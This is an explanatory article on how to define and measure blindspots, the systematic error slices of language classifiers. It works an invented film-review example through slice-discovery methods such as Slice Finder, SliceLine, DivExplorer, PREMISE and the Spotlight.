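# Blindspots in language classifiers: how to define and measure the inputs on which a model systematically fails

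## What a blindspot is, and why low accuracy alone does not define one

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, positive or negative. Most classifiers today are language models, and the good ones are usually right, but their mistakes may be concentrated in certain kinds of text. A model may do well on reviews in general and badly on sarcastic ones, and a single figure for overall accuracy would not reveal the difference. When a model does worse on some subset of its inputs for a reason other than chance, researchers call that subset a blindspot.

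Researchers agree on roughly that much. The words "some part" are a problem, though, because a set of texts can be divided in a great many ways, and nearly all of them are useless.

### One classifier and its vocabulary

*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) examined DistilBERT, a small language model, as a classifier of Amazon product reviews. In this role DistilBERT is a task model, which is a model trained or prompted to do one defined job, in this case calling each review positive or negative. A review's label is the answer counted as correct, and for product reviews it usually comes from the customer's star rating. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026), for example, counted one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, and left out three-star reviews.

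Accuracy is the share of texts on which the model's answer matches the label. For DistilBERT on the Amazon reviews, it was 89%. Developers measure accuracy on held-out data, which are labelled examples that weren't used to train the model. When someone is checking a suspected blindspot, the examples also can't be ones that were used to find it. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly. Its few mistakes on that data are therefore a poor guide to how it will do on new texts.

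Many methods look for blindspots using two more quantities, confidence and embeddings. The classifier produces a confidence with each answer, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it favours that label, and it can be 0.99 confident and wrong. The model also turns each review into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in DistilBERT's last hidden layer), and similar texts tend to have embeddings that are close together.

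A task model does not need special training. In February 2026, Rajiv and colleagues asked three general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer "positive" or "negative" for 500 French product reviews. All three scored between 95% and 97%. Each classified 248 of the 250 negative reviews correctly, but only 229 to 236 of the 250 positive ones. The study is small, but it shows that a recent model can have high average accuracy and still be less accurate on one class than on the other.

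### Two slices with the same accuracy

In an invented example, a sentiment classifier classifies 10,000 held-out film reviews and gets 800 wrong, for an accuracy of 92%. Someone going through the mistakes notices two slices, where a slice is any subset of the inputs defined by some criterion. Slice A is the 600 reviews that contain negated praise, such as "hardly a triumph" or "I can't say I enjoyed it". Slice B is the 25 reviews that contain the rare word "gossamer".

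| Invented data | Reviews | Errors | Accuracy | Errors expected at the overall rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out reviews | 10,000 | 800 | 92% | 800 |
| Slice A: negated praise | 600 | 120 | 80% | 48 |
| Slice B: one rare word | 25 | 5 | 80% | 2 |

Accuracy on both slices is twelve points below the overall figure, but the evidence for a real weakness is much stronger for negated praise than for slice B. At the overall error rate, the model would misclassify about 48 of the 600 negated-praise reviews, but it misclassified 120. In slice B, the expected number of errors is 2 and the actual number is 5. If the model had classified three more of those reviews correctly, its accuracy on slice B would match the overall figure.

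Both slices are realistic. Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, reported an error rate of 16.8% on reviews with complex negation and 7.9% on standard ones, using a well-known collection of IMDb film reviews. They do not explain how they sorted the reviews, and the rates do not seem to come from their best model, which misclassified only 7% of reviews overall. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had found a higher failure rate on negation when they tested BERT, an earlier language model that scored 92.7% on a standard sentiment test. It failed on 74% of sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

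Models have improved enormously since then, but negation still causes errors. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions, then asked the same questions with "not" or a similar word inserted. When the first answer was correct, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated it under negation about 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. The study tested question answering, so it does not establish that these models misread negated praise in a review.

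Slice B closely resembles one of the weak groups that Rajani and colleagues list for DistilBERT. That group contains 13 reviews of SD cards, on which the model's accuracy is 61%, compared with 89% overall. This works out to five errors, when we would expect one or two at the overall rate.

### The simplest definition, and the set of all errors

The simplest definition anyone could write down is that a blindspot is a subset with accuracy below the overall figure. In symbols, let D be the held-out set of reviews x with labels y, let f be the model, and let S be a non-empty subset of D. Then

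$$\mathrm{acc}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S is a blindspot whenever acc(S) < acc(D).

Slices A and B both qualify, and so does the set of all 800 reviews that the model got wrong. Accuracy on that set is zero, so no subset can have a larger gap. But the set is defined by the model's errors, so a developer learns nothing from its low accuracy.

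Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) raise this objection in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, where an auditor must decide which groups of people should have matching error rates. They argue that the auditor cannot include every possible group, because any imperfect classifier would then count as unfair to the people it misclassified. They compare such a demand to overfitting, in which a rule fits one set of data so closely that it captures accidental patterns. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) makes the same point about criminal trials, where some group, however artificial, would always violate a requirement of equal error rates.

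The set of all errors is only one of many blindspots under the simplest definition. Every non-empty subset of the 800 errors has zero accuracy, and there are 2<sup>800</sup> − 1 such subsets, a number with 241 digits. One wrong review together with any eleven right ones also qualifies, because its accuracy is 91.7%, just below the overall 92%. Even if the 10,000 reviews are split into two piles by coin toss, one pile is a blindspot unless both have exactly the same accuracy. Any model that gets some answers right and some wrong has blindspots in this sense, so finding one is uninformative.

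Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, define an error slice as a slice whose accuracy is below some threshold δ. Lowering δ from 80% to 50% or 10% does not exclude the set of all errors, because accuracy on that set is zero. A minimum size does not exclude it either, since it has more members than slice A. Their definition excludes it by requiring the examples in a slice to share a specific attribute.

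### What a definition has to add

The first addition restricts which subsets count. Kearns and colleagues admit only groups that a structured class of functions can pick out from people's attributes, and they require the class to have a bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can divide in every possible way. A class flexible enough to divide the 10,000 reviews in every possible way can always pick out exactly the 800 errors. A class of rules of the form "contains the word w" ordinarily cannot. In the invented example, a reader can check whether a new review contains negated praise before knowing the model's answer, but can check whether the model got it wrong only afterwards.

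A measurement can nominally follow this restriction and still mislead. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. If a search method returns only the misclassified 10% of those pictures, the model appears to fail on all of them. Slice A could mislead in the same way. Its 120 errors all contain negated praise, and accuracy on them is zero, but the model is 80% accurate on negated praise overall. Accuracy must therefore be measured on every review that meets the criterion.

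Rajiv and colleagues found that 67% to 79% of the positive French reviews that each large model misclassified contained words such as "mais" (but) or "problème". This suggests a link between such words and the errors, but it does not give the models' accuracy on reviews that contain them. The study coded only the misclassified reviews, and many of the correctly classified ones may also contain "mais".

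The restriction is not enough by itself. Anyone can recognise a review that contains "gossamer" or any other rare word, and across thousands of words, a few will have five errors in 25 reviews by luck. So the second addition is evidence, from a statistical test or from fresh reviews, that the gap is more than chance.

That evidence also cannot replace the restriction. Suppose every review had an 8% chance of error, independently of the rest. The probability that 800 given reviews would all be misclassified is then 0.08<sup>800</sup>, so the set of all errors would easily pass a naive test. Such a test assumes that whoever chose the slice did not look at the errors. Both slices are only candidate blindspots until someone checks them on new data, though slice A is much more likely to be confirmed.

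### Systematic and isolated errors

Both additions separate systematic errors, which follow a recurring pattern, from isolated ones. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) describe how developers often have to go through thousands of failures, many of them one-offs. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, regard errors caused by noise in the data as relatively benign and those caused by bias or a badly specified model as much more serious. According to Rajani and colleagues, better-chosen data can repair systematic errors but not random ones.

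A single error doesn't show which sort it is. Slice A would have had about 48 errors even if negation made no difference, and the count doesn't identify which of the 120 those are. Still, one error can be a good reason to look for a pattern. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it incorrectly answered Montreal. They wondered whether the model associates cold places with northern ones, so they asked which direction one travels from Ulaanbaatar to Paris. It answered south, which is also wrong. Two errors make the hypothesis more interesting, but they don't establish the model's accuracy on questions of this kind. Cabrera and colleagues note that a single bug report can be enough to find and fix a fault in ordinary software, whereas developers need many examples of the same failure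 in a learned model before they can call it a pattern.

Researchers use the term "blind spot" loosely. Cabrera and colleagues use it interchangeably with "systematic failures" and "unknown unknowns". Elsewhere in machine learning, it can mean a developer's oversight or, for Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, a model's confident misreading of an idiom or metaphor.

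### Four views and where they part

Researchers restrict the subsets in different ways, which gives four views of what a blindspot is. Much of the work concerns images. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a paper on comparing language models, notes that the search methods had covered only a few constrained language tasks, such as sentiment analysis.

- **A rule that picks out errors.** Hedderich and colleagues look for combinations of words that occur mainly in misclassified texts, such as "how" with "many", which might point to trouble with counting.
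- **A region where similar inputs fail.** d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search the space of embeddings for neighbourhoods of high error, and in Amazon reviews one such neighbourhood brought up reviews in Spanish.
- **A group people can name.** Plumb and colleagues require that a concept humans understand unites the members.
- **A failure with a known cause.** Ribeiro and colleagues start from an ability that the task demands, such as handling negation, and write test sentences that isolate it.

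Slice A might well meet all four criteria. Slice B fits a rule perfectly, but its reviews may share nothing except the word "gossamer", and nobody has explained why that word would mislead a model.

The views differ on four points. The first is what it takes to call a cluster of errors non-random, particularly after a computer has searched thousands of slices. The second is how large the gap must be and what to measure it against. Slice A, for example, is 12 points below the whole collection but 12.8 points below the reviews outside the slice. The third is whether the model is at fault. When d'Eon and colleagues looked at the Amazon reviews with the highest losses, where the model most confidently predicted a different label from the one given, they found that almost all were mislabeled. The fourth is how often the search methods find real blindspots. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023),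 in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed people the slices that two such methods had returned for an image model, asked them to describe in words where the model was weak, and checked the descriptions against further pictures. Only some of the descriptions held up.

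## The view that a blindspot is a rule that picks out errors

On the rule view, a blindspot is a slice of inputs that a precise condition picks out and on which the model fails unusually often. The condition acts as a slicing function, a rule or program that determines whether a given input belongs to the slice. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) argues for precise conditions using the example "the model is bad on long questions". People reach conclusions like this after reading through a model's mistakes, but nobody can check this one until someone defines "long", for instance as "longer than 20 tokens", where a token is a word or a piece of one.

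The best reason to want a rule is that other people can apply it to next month's reviews, or to another model, and may find that the claim of weakness is false. Descriptions in ordinary words are much looser. When Wu and colleagues asked experts to reproduce an error group from its published description, their groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) interviewed three data scientists who valued clear rules because less technical colleagues can understand them.

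### Why a slice has to include the correct answers

Errudite is a tool with a query language for writing such conditions. A query starts from the parts of an example, which in reading comprehension are the question, the passage, the correct answer and the model's prediction. Functions compute attributes of these parts, such as their length, their parts of speech, whether they name a person or a date, and how many words two of them share. The user combines these attributes using logical and arithmetic operators.

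Wu and colleagues used it to examine BiDAF, a question-answering model from 2016. Four of their ten study participants independently suspected that BiDAF identifies the type of answer a question needs but picks the wrong candidate when the text contains several of that type. For example, when asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it chose a composer who had arranged the theme in 1996. A query for such errors returned 192 cases, or 5.7% of BiDAF's errors, which looks like good support for the suspicion.

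But that query requires the answer to be wrong, so accuracy on the group is zero by construction, just as it is on the set of all errors. Without that condition, the group contains every question where the passage contains a rival candidate and the model chose an answer of the right type. BiDAF got 88% of those exactly right, compared with 68% of questions overall. Rival candidates alone also made little difference. Accuracy was 79% when the passage contained one and 80% for all questions whose answer was a named entity, such as a person or date. Participants who had believed in the distractor problem rejected or revised the idea after they built similar groups.

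This is why the paper recommends that error analysis cover correct predictions too. In the ten published analyses it surveys, researchers had examined only incorrect predictions, between 50 and 200 at a time and often less than 5% of the total.

The suspicion wasn't entirely wrong. Replacing the distractor with a meaningless symbol in the 192 failures made BiDAF switch to the right answer in 48% of them. Distractors can therefore cause individual errors without making the questions that contain them a blindspot.

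### Searching combinations of attributes

Errudite still depends on someone having a suspicion to test. Slice Finder searches for rules automatically. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) built it for tables of data, such as census records, and describe it in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. Each rule is a conjunction of attribute values, such as "country is Germany and gender is male". For reviews, the attributes might be the product category or the presence of a particular word.

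For each slice S, the program compares the model's average loss on S with its average loss on S′, which is all the remaining data. A loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. If it is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the average loss ψ is simply the error rate. The comparison uses two formulas:

$$\phi=\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}},\qquad t=\frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2/|S|+\sigma_{S'}^2/|S'|}}$$

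σ is the standard deviation of the losses. (The paper calls it the variance, but then squares it.) The effect size φ expresses the gap in units of the typical spread between examples. Welch's t expresses the gap in units of its standard error, so t, unlike φ, depends on the size of the slice. In the invented film-review example, φ is 0.38 for slice A, the 600 reviews with negated praise, and 0.35 for slice B, the 25 reviews that contain "gossamer", while t is 7.7 for A and 1.5 for B.

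The search proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with every slice defined by a single condition and computes its effect size.
2. Slices that reach a threshold T enter a queue, with larger slices ahead of smaller ones and effect size breaking ties.
3. The program takes slices from the queue in order and tests whether the higher loss is statistically significant. Those that pass go into the results.
4. Slices that failed either check get one more condition, and the process repeats until the program has found k slices or has nothing left to extend.

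Because the search runs so many tests, Slice Finder also adjusts its significance threshold as it goes.

Once the program reports a slice, it never adds conditions to narrow it. If it reports reviews containing "not", it won't also report short reviews containing "not", even if the model does far worse on them. Chung and colleagues intended this, since short rules are easier to understand and large slices matter more to overall performance. To test the search, they created problem slices by flipping half the labels within them. The search found these slices more accurately than a decision tree or a method that clustered similar examples.

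### Trading size against severity

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that the ban on extending a reported slice "might hide the most interesting slices with large errors". They replace the ordering and the tests with a single score:

$$sc=\alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|}-1\right)$$

The first bracket compares the average error on the slice with the average error on all n examples, and the second penalizes small slices. The user sets α, the weight on error. SliceLine returns the K highest-scoring slices that score above zero and meet a minimum size, by default 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.

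At α = 0.95, the value used in most of their experiments, slice A scores 0.95 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 15.7, or about 0.64. Slice B has the same error rate, but its size penalty lowers its score to −18.5. It is also below the minimum size, which would be 100 reviews.

The choice of α matters more than the paper suggests. By the formula, when α = 0.5, a slice with twice the relative error and half the size of another has twice the score, so the two scores are equal only at zero. Sagadeeva and Boehm say that the two slices have the same score, and describe the two parts of the score as balanced at this setting. A slice can contain at most all of the errors, so its relative error can never exceed n/|S|, and no slice can score above zero when α is 0.5 or less. Slice A scores above zero only when α is above roughly 0.91. Whether negated praise counts as a blindspot therefore depends on the α that the user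 picks, and there is no obvious reason to pick 0.95 over 0.90.

SliceLine also guarantees that it finds the true top K slices. Adding a condition to a rule can only reduce the slice's size and its total error, so the program can calculate the best score that any extension of the rule could achieve and discard whole branches that cannot reach the top K. Even so, some datasets had so many large overlapping slices that the paper limited rules to three or four conditions. The minimum slice size also excludes many rules. In a dataset of advertising clicks with about 76 million attribute values, only 209 values met it. Most words in a large vocabulary are rare too, so a 1% minimum would exclude most single-word rules regardless of their errors.

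### Reporting every slice above a minimum size

DivExplorer, from Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, does not stop at k slices. It borrows from frequent itemset mining, a family of algorithms first used to find products that people buy together. An itemset is a conjunction of attribute values, and the program computes the divergence of every itemset I that covers more than a chosen share of the dataset D:

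$$\Delta_f(I)=f(I)-f(D)$$

The function f can be the error rate or a narrower measure such as the false positive rate. In a dataset about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labelled high-risk. This rate was 8.8% overall and 30.8% for African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, a divergence of 22 points.

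DivExplorer measures how much each item contributes to a group's divergence using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. It averages the change in divergence from adding an item, over every order in which the items can be added. For the COMPAS group, prior offences contributed most, followed by race, and sex contributed little.

Adding a condition can also shrink the gap. The false positive rate for African-American men was 6.2 points above the overall rate, but only 0.9 points above it for those with no prior offences. Pastor and colleagues call such a condition a corrective item. A search that stops once it has found a bad enough slice would miss corrective items, as well as any worse slices defined by more conditions.

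Some failures show up only when several conditions are considered together. One artificial dataset had ten yes/no attributes, with errors only where the first three had the same value. None of the three looked unusual on its own. Negated praise could easily work this way, since a model may handle both "hardly" and "triumph" well and still misclassify "hardly a triumph".

For significance, DivExplorer assumes at the outset that every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then updates on the data. With k⁺ errors and k⁻ correct answers, this gives a mean μ and a variance ν:

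$$\mu=\frac{k^++1}{k^++k^-+2},\qquad \nu=\frac{(k^++1)(k^-+1)}{(k^++k^-+2)^2(k^++k^-+3)},\qquad t=\frac{|\mu_I-\mu_D|}{\sqrt{\nu_I+\nu_D}}$$

The text calls ν the standard deviation, but the expression is the variance, and t uses it correctly as one.

| Invented data | Slice A: negated praise | Slice B: one rare word |
|---|---|---|
| Slice Finder: effect size | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Slice Finder: t | 7.7 | 1.5 |
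| SliceLine: score at α = 0.95 | 0.64 | −18.5 |
| DivExplorer: divergence in error rate | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| DivExplorer: t | 7.3 | 1.8 |

The two measures that ignore size barely distinguish the slices. DivExplorer's t is a little higher than Slice Finder's for slice B because DivExplorer's starting assumption in effect adds one error and one correct answer to every slice. This barely changes the estimated error rate on 600 reviews, but raises it from 20% to 22% on 25 reviews.

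### Rules that shorten the description of the data

All three programs were built for tables with tens or at most hundreds of columns. A text dataset has thousands of distinct words, and a search over their combinations can return thousands of overlapping rules. Hedderich and colleagues designed PREMISE to return a small set of rules with little repetition.

PREMISE replaces each text's original label with "correct" or "error", according to whether the classifier got it right. It represents each text as the set of words it contains, ignoring their order. A pattern consists of words joined by AND, and any of these words can be replaced by a group of alternatives joined by exclusive OR (XOR), meaning that exactly one of them appears. For example, "what" AND ("color" XOR "colors" XOR "colour") matches questions about colour in any of three forms. To find plausible alternatives, PREMISE looks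 up each word's five nearest neighbours in a separate set of word embeddings.

It chooses among patterns by the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best model of some data is the one that compresses it most. Imagine sending the texts to someone who already knows which ones the classifier got wrong. The message consists of a list of patterns M, followed by the data D encoded with their help, and PREMISE tries to minimise the total length in bits:

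$$L(M)+L(D\mid M)$$

If a pattern is equally common among errors and correct cases, the receiver's knowledge of which cases are errors does not reduce the number of bits needed to send the pattern's locations. Sending the locations separately for the two groups takes fewer bits when the pattern is much more common in one of them.

The film reviews show how this works. Suppose for now that negated praise is a single yes/no attribute, like a word. There are $\binom{10000}{600}$ ways to choose the 600 reviews that have it, and identifying one of those ways takes the base-2 logarithm of that number in bits. The alternative is to choose 120 of the 800 errors, and then 480 of the 9,200 correct cases:

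$$\log_2\binom{10000}{600}\approx 3268.6$$

$$\log_2\binom{800}{120}+\log_2\binom{9200}{480}\approx 483.2+2713.4=3196.6$$

For slice A, separate coding saves about 72 bits. For slice B, the same calculation gives 248.5 bits with a single code and 41.3 + 202.2 = 243.5 with two, a saving of about 5. The message must also specify the pattern, which takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, if the pattern is one word from a vocabulary of 10,000. The saving is well above 13 bits for slice A but below it for slice B, although accuracy on both is 80%.

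This sketch leaves out some of what PREMISE encodes for each pattern, namely its number of clauses and the counts that the codes rely on. With these included, a one-word pattern here takes around 34 bits by a standard approximation. Slice A's pattern would still save about 38 bits overall, while slice B's would add 29. A pattern that covered negated praise would also need several words, and naming three words in one clause takes 37 bits before the rest is encoded. It would miss some of the 600 reviews and match others that don't belong, so the real saving could be much smaller than 72 bits.

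A more serious simplification concerns words that occur together. Suppose "ice" and "cream" appear in the same 100 reviews and nowhere else. PREMISE can encode their locations once instead of twice, which saves about 800 bits even if the classifier is no worse on those reviews. Compression alone therefore does not show a link with errors, so PREMISE also requires each candidate to pass Fisher's exact test at a 1% threshold. The test gives the probability of a split between errors and correct cases at least as uneven as the one observed, if the pattern were unrelated to errors. Slice B would also fail this test, because five or more errors in 25 reviews would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time.

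There are far too many possible sets of patterns to try them all, so PREMISE starts with single words and repeatedly adds a pattern, extends one or merges two, choosing the change that saves the most bits, until no change helps. Hedderich and colleagues describe the algorithm as free of hyperparameters, meaning settings that the user must tune. This is true in that they kept the same settings throughout, but someone still had to choose the 1% threshold, the five neighbours and a minimum overlap between words.

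### What PREMISE found

The main trial was on visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about a picture. It covered two models, Visual7W from 2016, with 54% accuracy on four-option questions, and LXMERT from 2019, with 70%. For both, PREMISE linked questions containing both "how" and "many" to errors. In *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) note that other researchers had already identified the trouble with counting through manual analysis, so the pattern agrees with independent evidence. PREMISE also found error patterns involving colour and spatial position for Visual7W but not for LXMERT, perhaps because LXMERT handles them better.

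Some patterns were more common among correct answers, and these were informative about the dataset. The answer to questions about who took the photo was nearly always "photographer", so they were easier than they sound. Visual7W also did well on questions containing "clock" and "time", because the expected answer was usually a placeholder for words outside its vocabulary, and the model could be marked correct without giving a time.

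Adding the correct answer to each text as an extra item gave finer patterns. The model did well on "when" questions if the correct answer was "daytime" or "nighttime" and badly if it was "morning" or "evening". These patterns help diagnose errors, but a developer can't use them to sort new questions, because that requires knowing the answers.

Other pattern miners returned very different numbers of patterns from the same data:

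| Method | Patterns for Visual7W | Patterns for LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| PREMISE | 55 (29 for errors) | 75 (41 for errors) |
| Decision tree | 4,309 | 3,371 |
| SPuManTE, which finds statistically significant patterns | 575 | 951 |
| Subgroup discovery | 100 (set by the user) | 100 (set by the user) |
| CLASSY, which learns lists of rules | 19 | 36 |
| CORTANA, a subgroup discovery tool | 15 | 2 |
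| GRAB, which looks for a small set of rules | 1 | 1 |

Slice Finder is missing because it did not complete a run within 12 hours. A short list isn't necessarily better, and nobody knows the true set of patterns for these models. The paper's case against the other methods is based on what their lists contained. Subgroup discovery often had ten or more patterns for what appeared to be one cause, and most of CLASSY's patterns were single words.

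Synthetic data allow a stricter comparison because the experimenter knows which patterns they contain. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery, PREMISE scored close to 1 in most tests, while CORTANA usually scored below 0.6 and subgroup discovery below 0.4. But the planted patterns were combinations of items that occurred mostly under one label, which is the kind of pattern PREMISE is designed to find. The result shows that PREMISE finds such patterns when they exist, but the weaknesses of real classifiers may not take this form.

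The most practical evidence comes from repairing a model. Hedderich and colleagues tested a model that finds names in text. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed names and false ones, was 0.93 on the news stories it was trained for and 0.61 on a broader collection. PREMISE returned 190 patterns for the new collection. Further training on five sentences for each of the top 50 patterns raised the score to 0.67, while randomly chosen sentences raised it only to 0.62. However, several of the patterns pointed to differences in labelling, which shows that a rule can reliably pick out errors that aren't the model's fault. "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel", for example, marked Bible passages in which nobody had labelled the names.

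### Whether rules over words miss the meaning

One objection to this view is that people can express the same idea in many ways, and can use the same words to express opposite ideas. "Hardly a triumph" and "I can't say I enjoyed it" are both negative but have no words in common. A rule that picks out the second by the word "can't" would also pick out "I can't wait to see it again", which is positive. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that words "may not have any meaning on their own", which makes it difficult to interpret what a group of texts has in common.

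PREMISE's alternatives help with "color" and "colour", but they do little for negated praise, where the meaning depends on how the words relate. Using word order can capture some of these relations. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, look for sequences of words that go with a particular prediction. In one example, a sentiment model labels reviews negative when they contain "because he's", a phrase that expresses no sentiment. To check that the phrase is responsible, they insert it into other contexts where the model is nearly undecided and see whether the prediction stays negative. On a reading-comprehension dataset, their method detected every misleading phrase they had planted in the training data.

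The work on DISCO also suggests a partial reply to the objection. If a classifier reacts to a phrase regardless of its meaning, then a rule that ignores meaning is the right way to describe the problem. But DISCO's rules predict the model's answer, which isn't always wrong. "Because he's" would define a blindspot only if accuracy were lower across all the reviews that contain it. The evidence is also limited to two-way classification with older models such as BERT.

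A rule can test for more than particular words. Errudite's conditions can use grammar and entity types, and a developer could add an attribute called "contains negated praise". A person or another program would then have to decide which reviews have it, and those decisions could be wrong or hard to reproduce. Slice A seems to require an attribute like this. Its rule would be exact in form, but the reproducibility that makes rules attractive would depend on how consistently the attribute is assigned.

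### Rules for language-model systems in 2025 and 2026

Speed was the other obstacle to using rules on text. With 100 attributes of two values each, there are 1.3 million rules of up to three conditions. Divisi, the tool that Sivaraman and colleagues released in 2025, avoids trying them all by picking a random sample of examples, 100 by default, and considering only rules that match at least one of them. It scores the single-condition rules, keeps the best 50 under each measure, adds one condition to each, and repeats. A slice that covers 6% of the data, as negated praise does, has a 99.8% chance of including at least one of 100 random examples, however large the dataset is.

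On 200,000 Yelp reviews with 2,000 text features, Divisi was up to 100 times faster than a search like Slice Finder's, while a method based on DivExplorer ran out of memory. Divisi's faster search can miss slices, especially small ones. Divisi searches one part of the data and reports each slice's figures from another, so the error rate a user sees does not come from the examples used to find the rule.

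Divisi has been used to look for patterns in prompts that lead a language model to give unsafe responses. It has also been suggested for finding which kinds of prompt one model answers correctly more often than another. Neither use requires access to the model's internal workings. The rules describe the prompts, and the outcome can be anything recorded as yes or no.

Slices are also used to test updates to a language-model system. A new version may be better overall and still fail on cases that the old one handled, so one failed case is weak evidence of a fault, and the overall score may hide a real one. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate test, in which an update fails if performance on at least one slice drops below a threshold, such as the previous version's level. This works only if the slices stay the same between versions, and a written rule would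 keep them the same.

CASPER, however, defines its own slices by signals in a system's logs rather than by rules over words. Its test case is a system that repairs software faults, and the signals include how often the system moved between reading code, editing and testing, and what share of the files in the accepted repair it also edited. A slice is a set of tasks that have similar values on these signals and on which the system mostly succeeds or mostly fails. Muse and colleagues found that performance was much more consistent within these slices than within groups from two standard clustering methods. But a developer can't tell from a new fault's description which slice it belongs to, because the system has to attempt the repair first. The file signal also requires knowing the accepted repair.

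## The view that a blindspot is a region where similar inputs fail

A rule can only use attributes that someone has thought to record. But if inputs that fail for the same reason have similar embeddings, a developer can search the embedding space for regions where the model does badly without recording any attributes first, then work out what the inputs there have in common. A good embedding might put "hardly a triumph" close to "I can't say I enjoyed it" despite the different wording.

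The case for this view is strongest when nobody would have guessed the weakness. d'Eon and colleagues point out that an image classifier might fail on a particular age group, pose, background or kind of lighting, and that nobody can anticipate every possibility. When they searched for weaknesses in a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews, the first region they found contained reviews in Spanish, which they hadn't expected because the dataset was otherwise in English.

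### Moving a window to where the loss is high

Their method, the Spotlight, uses the classifier's last hidden layer as the embedding. Each review i has an embedding z<sub>i</sub> and a loss ℓ<sub>i</sub>, which is highest for confident errors. The program places a window with its centre at a point μ and gives each review a weight k<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1:

$$k_i=\max\left(1-\tau\lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2,\;0\right)$$

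A review at the centre has a weight of 1. The weight falls with the square of the distance and reaches zero at a distance of 1/√τ, so a larger τ means a smaller window. If τ is 0.25, a review at distance 1 has a weight of 0.75, and reviews at distance 2 or more have none. The program then looks for the window with the highest weighted average loss, as long as the weights add up to at least S:

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\;\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i k_i\ge S$$

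Without the minimum size S, the window could shrink onto the single review with the highest loss. The search starts with a window that covers the whole dataset, then moves and narrows it over 5,000 small steps. To find a second region, the program reduces the loss of each review according to its weight in the first window and searches again.

The user has to choose S. d'Eon and colleagues found that windows holding about 0.1% of the data were too small to show a common theme, while windows of about 10% included too many inputs with low losses. They settled on 5% for text, which would be 500 of the 10,000 invented film reviews. If the embedding grouped the 600 reviews with negated praise together, a window over them would have an error rate of about 20%. A window centred on the 25 "gossamer" reviews would also include about 475 others. If those failed at the overall rate of 8%, the window's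 error rate would be only 8.6%.

For the Amazon test, d'Eon and colleagues ran the Spotlight on 20,000 reviews, using a DistilBERT model trained on English sentences. They had trouble finding patterns by reading the reviews in each window, so they listed the words that were unusually common there. The first list included "que", "como", "y" and "las". These reviews were in Spanish, and DistilBERT consistently classified them as negative. They don't report its accuracy on the Spanish reviews, but if half were positive, a model that called them all negative would be about 50% accurate.

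The other two windows are harder to interpret. d'Eon and colleagues describe the second as long-winded reviews of novels, yet its most characteristic words include "super", "wearing", "job" and "slip". They describe the third as reviews that mention customer service. Its characteristic words include "returned" and "problem", but also "que" and "las", so it seems to contain some Spanish reviews too.

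A search for single-word rules might also have found the Spanish reviews, through a word such as "que". The Spotlight would have a clearer advantage in finding a weakness that isn't tied to any particular word, but the Amazon results don't include a confirmed example.

### Clusters that take errors into account

The Spotlight measures error only by the size of the loss, which can be the same for a positive review that the model classifies as negative and a negative review that it classifies as positive. One window may therefore mix the two kinds of error. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) try to separate them with an error-aware mixture model.

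A mixture model treats the data as coming from several overlapping groups and estimates the centre, spread and size of each. Domino's groups describe three things about each input: its embedding z, its label y and the model's prediction ŷ. Within a group S<sub>j</sub>, the embeddings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and each possible label and prediction has a fixed probability. The program looks for the groups that maximise

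$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

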